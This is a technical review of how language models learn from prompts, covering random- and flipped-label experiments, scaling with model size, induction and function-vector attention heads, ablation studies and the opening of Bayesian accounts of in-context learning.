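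Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all models by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Scores also hardly rose with more than eight demonstrations, which is less than one would expect if the models were learning from the input-label pairs.

Further tests by Min and colleagues showed that the demonstrations helped by indicating the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method. When the researchers broke up the format by listing only inputs or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse.

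Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning also includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model *can* learn a new rule from the prompt. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are still correct, and the rest do not follow any other consistent rule. Even a model that could learn a new rule would have none to learn, so it would be sensible for it to rely on prior knowledge.

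Min and colleagues also ran a stronger test, in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a 774-million-parameter model with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice, but its performance in classification fell by nearly 10%. Wrong labels in classification can form a consistent opposite rule. A multiple-choice question usually has several wrong answers, and picking one of them does not teach the model anything about the next question.

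### Larger models follow flipped labels

A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023; cited in other papers as Wei et al.) tested flipped and meaningless labels on models of very different sizes. The study used seven classification tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and five families of models from OpenAI and Google. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label.

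As the researchers flipped more of the labels, small models' accuracy hardly changed and often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. The largest models' accuracy fell far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Following the demonstrations perfectly would have given about 10%. In a blog post about the study, Wei and Zhou (2023) attribute this drop to a different OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%.

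GPT-3 counts as a small model in this study. With flipped labels, even its 175-billion-parameter version fell only to the level of guessing. This complicates the claim that the ability depends on size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, so Lu and colleagues had to assume that the models in each family were in order of size. These models were also trained differently from GPT-3. The cleanest evidence comes from PaLM, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure.

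With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and large models gained more from additional demonstrations. Only the largest models could learn the new labels on the hardest tasks. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. On sentiment analysis, even small models could learn the new labels to some extent.

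Lu and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning meaningless labels. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But instruction tuning also made the models less likely to follow flipped labels, and no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. The models could evidently learn a mapping from demonstrations, but they gave more weight to the ordinary meanings of the words. One likely reason is that instruction tuning uses labels in their ordinary meanings. This does not hold for all instruction-tuned models, since text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, followed the flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model.

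### Which of the two abilities grows with size

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's OPT models with up to 66 billion and its LLaMA models with up to 65 billion. They used random labels to measure task recognition. For task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. Even a number can carry some meaning, since the models tended to associate "0" with negative reviews. The researchers therefore changed which replacement stood for which label with every test question.

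Accuracy with random labels changed little with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with only eight demonstrations. Small models can therefore recognise a task from a few demonstrations, and larger models and longer prompts do not improve this ability much. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. The largest models did much better with 32 demonstrations that used abstract labels consistently than with 32 that used familiar labels at random. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 and the largest OPT model did as well when numbers replaced the true labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

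These results help answer whether a larger model gains more from its prompt because it knows more or because it learns better. In classification, only the part of the gain that depends on how inputs are paired with labels grows with model size. Small models benefit mostly from recognising the task, which takes only a few demonstrations.

The two abilities also seem to be partly separate within a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) linked them to different attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

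### How the random-label and flipped-label results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between the results of Min and colleagues and those of Lu and colleagues comes from differences in their tests. A model that combines prior knowledge with evidence from the prompt can ignore random labels and still follow flipped ones, because random labels largely cancel out while flipped labels consistently support the reversed mapping. We would also expect this under a Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which demonstrations are evidence about which task the text contains.

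Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences directly in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model 12 demonstrations, once with the ordinary labels and once with the labels swapped. In each case they measured how strongly the model preferred the label that the demonstrations called for, as a difference in log-probability. With ordinary labels, the preference is the sum of two parts: R, which follows the demonstrations, and P, which follows the meanings of the words. With swapped labels, the two parts oppose each other:

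ordinary labels: R + P
swapped labels: R − P

Half the sum of the two measurements gives R, and half their difference gives P. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the preference with ordinary labels was 5.4 nats, of which about 2.9 came from the demonstrations (R) and 2.5 from the words (P). With swapped labels, the two oppose each other, leaving about 0.3 or 0.4 nats, so the model gives the label that the demonstrations call for only about 1.4 times the probability of the other one. The model had learned a good deal from the demonstrations, but its prior knowledge was almost as strong, so its accuracy would be near 50%, as if it had learned nothing.

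The two studies also covered different models. Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and tested GPT-3 on only six datasets. Lu and colleagues wrote that their findings agree with the earlier study up to the size of GPT-3, and that only larger models learn the mapping. Pan and colleagues likewise found that the gap between scores with true and random labels was small in small models and widened with size, because only the scores with true labels improved.

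Min and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to instruction-following models, but text-davinci-002 is a clear counterexample. The pairing of inputs with labels also affects small models. GPT-3's accuracy fell to chance when all labels were flipped, whereas a model that ignored the pairs would have kept its accuracy. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate. Wrong labels barely affected MetaICL, possibly because of its special training rather than its size.

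The size at which models begin to learn from labels depends on the task, the strength of the prior knowledge and the number of demonstrations. GPT-3 learned number labels in the experiments by Pan and colleagues but could not override familiar labels in those by Lu and colleagues. Overriding is harder because the model has to learn the new mapping and also give it more weight than the old one.

### Why larger models are also easier to mislead

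A model that relies heavily on its demonstrations will also learn the mistakes in them. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on two very simple models that can be solved exactly.

In the first, each demonstration is a list of numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The network has to infer the weights from the demonstrations. The network's size is its rank, r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. A small network that has been trained as well as possible keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the others. A larger network also uses directions in which the inputs vary less.

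If the major directions contain everything the task needs, the minor ones add only chance patterns. The larger network, with rank r′, then has an extra error of approximately

(r′ − r) / M × (S + σ²)

Here M is the number of demonstrations, S is the strength of the true signal and σ² is the amount of random error in the labels. With 16 demonstrations, eight additional directions add half of σ² to the error. More demonstrations reduce this added error because chance patterns average out. If the task does depend on a minor direction, the larger network has an advantage, since the smaller one cannot use that direction.

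The second model must learn a rule that depends on whether two hidden features match, and its size is measured by its number of attention heads. The result is similar. In one example, a network with eight heads picks up twice as much noise as one with four.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. As they flipped more labels, the larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. In another test, when they added an irrelevant sentence to a film review, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both.

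The theory fits scattered errors better than a complete reversal of the labels. Flipping every label creates a different, consistent rule rather than noise. In the regression model, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction for small and large networks alike. Nothing in that model corresponds to prior knowledge of what "positive" means. The theory therefore explains why a larger model might be more sensitive to a few wrong labels, but not why a small language model keeps its original answers when every label is flipped.

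### Flipped labels in newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested altered labels again, mostly with small open models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and concluded that few-shot prompts cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on a set of film reviews with true labels and 47.4% with flipped ones.

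The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The main measure is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. In a task with two labels, no answer can match both, so the share is zero whatever the model does. The accuracy figures are more informative and show that the model does respond to the demonstrations. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Accuracy might have fallen well below 50% with 32 demonstrations, the number Lu and colleagues used.

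Other results suggest that small models can follow flipped labels under the right conditions:

- Gao and Gao observed the effect in a family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although Lu and colleagues had found it only in much larger ones.
- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with about 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. Some of these models use a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text.
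- In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model followed flipped labels on some tasks when it reasoned step by step before answering.
- *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model came to follow flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona.

The sizes that Lu and colleagues reported therefore describe the models and prompts of 2022 and 2023, much as the thresholds for arithmetic did.

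Small models can even follow labels too readily. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels. Qwen3-8B was never right with eight "cat" labels, but was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog". This fits the finding by Min and colleagues that models use demonstrations to learn which answers are possible. Random labels do little harm partly because they still include every option. A prompt in which every answer is "cat" is also reasonable evidence that the next answer will be "cat".

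Demonstrations can have more influence than written rules. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort political texts into categories whose definitions had been swapped. On news reports about protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the new definitions 11% of the time and the original meanings 56% of the time. Changing the labels on demonstrations did redirect the answers, and models followed the new definitions much more often when the demonstrations matched those definitions. Fine-tuning on the original labels made the models stick more closely to the original meanings.

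Demonstrations can also help newer models that process images overcome prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4 on pictures altered to show, for example, an unexpected number of objects. Without demonstrations, the models often gave the correct count a probability near zero, but 16 demonstrations raised it substantially. Overriding prior knowledge is easier here than with flipped labels, because the demonstrations are true and the evidence is in the picture.

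These experiments provide little evidence about the leading commercial models of 2026, which matter most for the question of size. Those models can very likely follow a flipped rule, especially when they can reason before answering. It is less clear whether they would do so by default, because a model trained to be helpful might treat the flipped labels as mistakes.

### Tasks with unfamiliar patterns

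Label experiments change the names of familiar categories, but a stricter test of learning uses material that cannot have been in the training text. *Illusion or Algorithm?* runs such a test on the Pythia models, which come in many sizes and have saved copies available from different stages of training. In one task, the model is given a sequence of random tokens, then other random tokens, then the start of the first sequence again, which it has to continue. In another, it has to work out from demonstrations which token in each sequence is the answer, such as the second.

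The models could follow such patterns, although the sequences were almost certainly new to them. This counts against the view that in-context learning only reproduces memorised text. But the models did worse when the patterns consisted of rare tokens, whereas a general procedure for copying symbols, like one in a computer program, would work equally well with any token. The researchers conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of such a procedure. They also found that the ability to do the more complex tasks developed gradually and predictably during training.

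Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, studied a task in which the model has to build up a map. Each point on a grid has the name of a fruit, and the prompt lists the fruits along a random walk between neighbouring points, without showing the grid itself. The prompt then gives a few pairs of fruits in which the second is two steps to the right of the first, and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a new one.

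Models did badly on this task when the prompt described only one grid. They did better when the prompt first gave up to 32 solved examples from other grids, where the fruits were in different places. The answers to those examples were useless for the new grid, so the models could not have improved by copying them. The examples helped even when the other grids had a different shape from the new one.

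The researchers then examined the numbers inside three Qwen3 models. From these they could reconstruct which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without the additional demonstrations, so the models had already formed a map from the random walk. Removing this information hurt performance more in prompts with demonstrations than in prompts without them. The demonstrations seem to have helped the models use a map they already had. This is not clearly task recognition, because the grid is new and the model cannot simply recall it, or task learning, because the demonstrations do not teach the model the grid.

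### What a choice between a few labels cannot show

A model has little to learn when the demonstrations use two meaningless labels. Once it has recognised that the task is about sentiment, it only has to decide whether "foo" means positive or negative. That takes a single bit of information, which one clear demonstration can supply. The model does not have to learn what makes a review favourable. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be connecting the new symbols to concepts it already has, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

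Lu and colleagues also tested a less familiar rule, in which each input was a list of 16 numbers and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold not given in the prompt. With 32 demonstrations, the largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and smaller ones scored no more than 9 points above it. This is better evidence of learning a new rule, but the models did much worse than on sentiment.

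A model may also perform well with new labels by copying the labels of similar examples rather than inferring a general rule. Mishra and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled each new text, which improved accuracy considerably on two of their three tasks. A simple program that gave each text the most common label among those demonstrations achieved 74% to 93% of that improvement without using a language model to choose the label.

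Results may differ for tasks with longer answers. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the answers among the demonstrations given to two audio models. Emotion recognition accuracy hardly changed, but speech transcription became noticeably worse. GPT-3's word puzzles require the model to write out a new word each time, so they also depend on more than knowing which answers are possible.

Finally, tests with flipped labels measure whether a model follows the labels or its prior knowledge, so they can understate its ability to learn. Flan-PaLM learned meaningless labels better than PaLM but followed flipped ones less. Judging the two models by flipped labels alone would wrongly rank PaLM as the better learner.

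## Prediction loss and attention heads: what larger models do with context

Prediction loss is a broader measure of in-context learning than experiments with altered labels, because it can show how much earlier tokens help a model predict later ones in any text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures this with a single number, the in-context learning score. The score is the average loss at token 500 minus the average loss at token 50, taken over many texts. The paper's scores are therefore negative, but later papers usually reverse the subtraction and report positive ones. By token 50, the language and type of document are normally clear, so the score mostly reflects what the model picks up after that.

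### The same score at very different sizes

The losses in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Olsson and colleagues found.

| | Loss at token 1 | Token 10 | Token 50 | Token 500 | In-context learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 − 3.5 = 0.4 |
| Large model | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 |

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, from tiny single-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Every trained model with at least two layers had a score of roughly 0.4 nats. The choice of tokens 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, so they also compared the last token in the window, token 8,192, with various earlier positions. The differences between models remained small, and for some positions the smaller models had slightly higher scores.

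The equal scores seem to conflict with GPT-3's few-shot accuracy, which rose with model size on most tasks. But larger models had a lower loss at every position, and they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out because it starts at token 50. In the table, the large model's loss falls by 3.7 nats between tokens 1 and 10, and the small model's by 2.9. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models know more about the world and therefore need less information from the text.

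The same fall in loss also adds more to the typical probability of the right token when the loss starts lower. A fall of 0.4 nats multiplies this probability by about 1.5, raising it from 2.0% to 3.0% for the small model in the table and from 5.5% to 8.2% for the large one. The large model's improvement is probably harder to achieve, since it already predicts the easier tokens well.

Finally, the score is an average over ordinary text, where few tokens depend on following demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues point out that even the ability to do arithmetic would barely change the average loss. A model can therefore become much better at few-shot tasks while its score stays the same.

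Few-shot performance and the in-context learning score can even move in opposite directions. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) followed models of up to 3 billion parameters through training. Few-shot performance improved, but the score fell because the models' predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones.

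Model size does matter when a test directly requires models to infer a new rule. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 100 rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits, such as reversing them. They wrote the digits with randomly chosen symbols to make prior knowledge less useful. Accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of demonstrations doubled, both in Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and in Evo2 models, which were trained on DNA. The language models gained more from additional parameters than the DNA models did.

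### An induction head, step by step

Models benefit from context partly because they can look up how a repeated sequence of tokens continued the last time it occurred. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) illustrate the process in *What Survives the Reset* with the sequence "a b c a b", which a model should continue with "c".

Two heads in different layers work together. The first, a previous-token head, attends at each position to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the model's representation of the current position.

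| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none |
| 2 | b | preceded by a |
| 3 | c | preceded by b |
| 4 | a | preceded by c |
| 5 | b | preceded by a |

The induction head is in a later layer, where it can use these records. At position 5 the current token is "b", so the head's query matches the key at position 3, which contains the record "preceded by b". The head attends to position 3, reads the token "c" from the value there, and makes "c" more probable as the next token.

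The procedure works for any tokens, even ones that have never appeared together before, so researchers can identify induction heads by giving a model the same series of random tokens twice. At each token of the second copy, they measure the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that came next in the first copy. Fittschen and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 30%. A head that spread its attention at random would have scored below 1% in their tests.

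Literal copying would not explain much few-shot learning, because demonstrations rarely contain the new question. But Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the copying test and also matched tokens by meaning. When the model processed a German sentence after its English and French versions, one of these heads attended to the words in those versions that corresponded to the next German word.

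Another head worked on a task similar to a few-shot prompt. Each line contained a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a label from 0 to 3 for that combination of categories. For example, "June grape" was labelled 1, as was every other month followed by a fruit. When the model had to predict a label, the head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. These examples show that an induction head can do more than copy, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

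### A sudden change early in training

Induction heads form abruptly. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, they appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which for the large models was 1% to 2% of the way through training. In the same period, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the training loss briefly fell faster. Models with only one layer, which cannot pass information from one head to another, showed none of these changes.

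The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* shows how the models' predictions changed. The name "Dursleys" occurs several times, and the models became much better at completing it. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Attention heads that predict a sequence will continue as it did before would produce both changes.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They could predict the timing from the length of the training texts and the number of texts processed per update. The heads became stronger when more of the training texts contained repeated pairs of tokens, so their attention to repetition seems to come from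 repetition in the data.

### Evidence that induction heads cause the gain

Two changes that happen at the same time may have a common cause. At that point in training, a model might be learning to combine the work of different layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design of some models so that a single layer could form an induction head. Normally, the key at position j describes the token at that position. In the modified models, each head could mix it with the key from the position before:

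new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets the proportion s, which is between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues also tested trained models by ablation, disabling a head and measuring what the model could no longer do. In small models made up only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads. In small models of the usual design, which also have other processing layers between the attention layers, induction heads contributed to the score, but it was less certain that they accounted for most of it. The researchers did not run ablations on their full-scale models and described their evidence there as mainly correlational.

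Fittschen and colleagues instead copied the mechanism into a new model. They trained a model with 127 million parameters on English text, then copied six of its attention heads, along with the first layer that these heads rely on, into a model with otherwise random weights. They trained the new model on 30 million words and compared its loss with that of a model started from scratch and a model that kept all the pretrained layers. Copying the six heads and the first layer gave 79% of the advantage that keeping all the layers had over starting from scratch. Copying the first layer and six randomly chosen heads gave 37%.

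The researchers also built an induction mechanism by hand, without copying any trained weights. It worked as well as keeping all the layers, lowering the loss from about 4.48 to 4.26 nats. The benefit shrank with further training, as the model trained from scratch formed its own induction heads. This is strong evidence that induction heads improve prediction early in training, although the researchers measured the average loss over whole texts rather than the gain at later tokens.

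Kapl and colleagues disabled the 9% of heads with the highest induction scores in models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured the change in loss at each token position. The loss increased more at later tokens than at early ones. Induction heads therefore help larger models use a long text, but this doesn't establish whether they also account for few-shot accuracy.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

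Another group of attention heads carries information about which task the prompt calls for. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, for example, the combined output of these heads at the end of the prompt is a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. When researchers add this vector to the model's calculations for a prompt that contains only the name of a new country, the model tends to answer with that country's capital.

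To find the heads responsible, researchers record each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, which makes the task hard to identify, and replace one head's output with its recorded average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models ten demonstrations of each of 19 tasks and disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads. They disabled a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over many prompts, which removed information about the particular prompt.

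Heads that score high as induction heads also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads can therefore also remove some that carry function vectors, which could explain why both kinds seemed to matter at first. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a great deal.

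The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, but the difference grew with model size. Function-vector scores did not rise steadily with size, however, so it is not clear why larger models rely more on function-vector heads.

In models with at least 345 million parameters, by contrast, removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. Few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score depend partly on different heads, which helps to explain why accuracy can rise with model size while the score hardly changes.

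The two kinds of head are nevertheless related. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, though, so this cannot be the only way they develop.

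Most of the tasks in these experiments, such as naming capitals or translating words, appear in a model's training data. The results are therefore better evidence about task recognition than about task learning.

### How several demonstrations combine

If a function vector represents the task, each demonstration must contribute to it somehow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the contributions, mainly in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They blocked attention so that the end of the prompt could draw only on the new question and one demonstration, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They repeated this for each demonstration and found that the vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum:

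v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector from demonstration i alone, and wᵢ is a weight that depends on the demonstration's place in the prompt. The sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vectors on average. Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations restored most of the accuracy that adding the full vector did.

When all the demonstrations are clear, their weights depend mostly on position, with later ones usually counting for more. But some demonstrations are ambiguous. If the task is to capitalise the first letter of a word, "paris → Paris" shows this, but "London → London" also fits a rule of copying the word unchanged. Wang and colleagues made prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. The function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones, and the difference was larger when the model could compare the demonstrations with one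 another while processing them.

Additional demonstrations may therefore help both by giving the model more estimates of the same task to combine and by making it more likely that at least one demonstration rules out a wrong interpretation. Wang and colleagues mostly used three to ten demonstrations, with a small check at 20, so it is uncertain whether the simple sum still holds for prompts with hundreds.

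### Models of similar size that gain more from context

Model size is not the only thing that affects how much a model gains from its prompt. Kapl and colleagues compared three ways of building a model with the same depth:

- A dense model has all its layers from the start, each with its own weights.
- A depth-grown model starts with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers copy the middle four layers and insert the copies, which then develop independently.
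- A looped model runs the text through some of its layers more than once, so it has fewer parameters for the same number of processing steps.

In the main comparison, each model processed a text in 36 steps and trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The dense and grown models each had about 3 billion parameters, and the looped model had about 2.45 billion. Growing the model reduced training computation by an estimated 26%, because the model was smaller for much of training.

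Both alternatives were worse than the dense model at predicting the first tokens of a text, but their predictions improved more later in the text. The grown model caught up at around token 1,000 and was better after that, while the looped model never caught up. A high in-context learning score can therefore come from poor early predictions as well as from good use of context, and only the grown model's result clearly shows better use of a long text.

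The models also differed in few-shot performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The grown model's lead over the dense one widened with more demonstrations and reached about 7 percentage points with eight. The looped model also led the dense one, but its lead had almost disappeared by eight demonstrations. On the knowledge test MMLU, the grown model scored 39.3% and the dense one 39.2%, so greater knowledge does not explain the grown model's lead on GSM8K.

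One possible reason is that growing a model also copies its induction heads. The 12 strongest induction heads in the finished 3-billion-parameter model descended from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four. In ablations, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the dense model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks.

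Kapl and colleagues trained only one language model of each design at each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance. A smaller experiment with four training runs per design supports the main finding. Grown and looped models were better than dense ones at predicting strings from artificial languages that they had not seen in training.

### When in-context learning fades

A model can solve many training problems either by using the context or by remembering the answer. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which strategy small transformers tend to use. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Each character always had the same label, so the model could store the label in its weights. It could also find the label in the sequence,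 which always included other images of the character it had to label.

Singh and colleagues tested the two strategies separately. To test learning from context, they gave the characters new labels in each sequence, so remembered labels were no help. To test memory, they used sequences in which the character to be labelled did not appear among the examples. Accuracy on the context test rose early in training and later fell, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so developers who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the model was losing its ability to learn from context.

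Earlier experiments with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began. Making the model deeper did not prevent it. Wider models lost the ability more slowly. So did models trained on more kinds of characters, which saw each kind less often. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, but the model then remembered few labels or none.

It is unclear why a model would give up in-context learning when it works. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches two images perfectly, because some of it always goes to the wrong examples, so a label memorised in training eventually gives a slightly lower loss. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning persisted when the image to be labelled matched one in the context, which supports this idea. *You Don't Need Feature Learning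 to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead proposes that a model learning to memorise its training tasks first reaches a simplified version of that solution, which also happens to work on new tasks. On this account, the model loses that ability as it fits the training tasks more closely.

Kapl and colleagues used a similar character test to compare their designs. After 40 million training steps, the grown and looped models had kept more of their ability to learn from context than a 12-layer dense model, but they remembered fewer labels. The grown model performed much like the four-layer model it had started from, so its advantage may come from having started shallow. In another version of the test, the labels changed with every sequence during training, so memorizing them could not help. All the designs then reached nearly 100% accuracy, although the 12-layer dense model took longer to begin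 improving. The way a model got its depth therefore affected whether it relied more on context or memory and how quickly it learned, but not whether it could learn from context.

There is less evidence that this kind of fading affects language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found it in models similar to BERT trained on ordinary text. One form of in-context learning fell to chance after fairly few training steps, while another declined much more slowly. But in the larger models studied by Yin and Steinhardt and by Kapl and colleagues, few-shot performance generally improved during training. Singh and colleagues think the many rare words in natural language may delay the decline by making it harder to store everything in the weights.

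### Head ablations and the largest models

If disabling certain heads lowers accuracy much more than disabling the same number of random heads, those heads contribute to the task in that model. Ablation is therefore better evidence of cause than two things appearing at the same point in training.

An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret. Another head may do the same thing, so that removing either one alone makes no difference. Other layers also process the heads' output, so it is difficult to say how much of an ability comes from the heads alone. The design of the test also matters a lot. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, induction heads seemed important for few-shot accuracy until the researchers separated them from function-vector heads.

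The largest models Yin and Steinhardt studied had about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is 25 times as large. They cite an earlier ablation study of a model with 66 billion parameters, but it did not separate the two kinds of head. The relative importance of these heads changed between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, so it could change again in larger models. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that large models, which have many more heads, might use combinations of heads that small models have no room for. Outside researchers cannot check this in commercial models whose developers keep the weights private.

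The few-shot tests in these studies also mostly required short answers after ten demonstrations, so they do not show which heads matter when a model reasons at length or is given thousands of examples. A successful ablation also locates only part of a computation: it can show that a head carries information about the task, but it cannot distinguish task recognition from task learning.

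## Theories of learning from the prompt and their scaling laws

There are two main accounts of how a language model uses the demonstrations in its prompt. In the Bayesian account, the model infers from them which of its training tasks the prompt contains. In the gradient-descent account, the model's layers carry out something like a short training run on the demonstrations, without changing the model's weights. Both accounts take the form of equations, so researchers can derive how accuracy should change with the number of demonstrations and, in some cases, with model size.

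### A prior over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the Bayesian account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually keeps to one pattern, which they call a concept. For example, a Wikipedia biography tends to give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Pretraining rewards a model for working out the concept from a document's first sentences, and the model can then do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the biography pattern makes "Polish" a likely continuation of "Marie Curie was".

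Before reading anything, the model has a prior, which is a probability for each task that reflects how common the task was in training. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each task given the demonstrations:

P(task | demonstrations) = P(task) × P(demonstrations | task) / P(demonstrations)

The model's prediction is an average of what each task would predict, weighted by the posterior:

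P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

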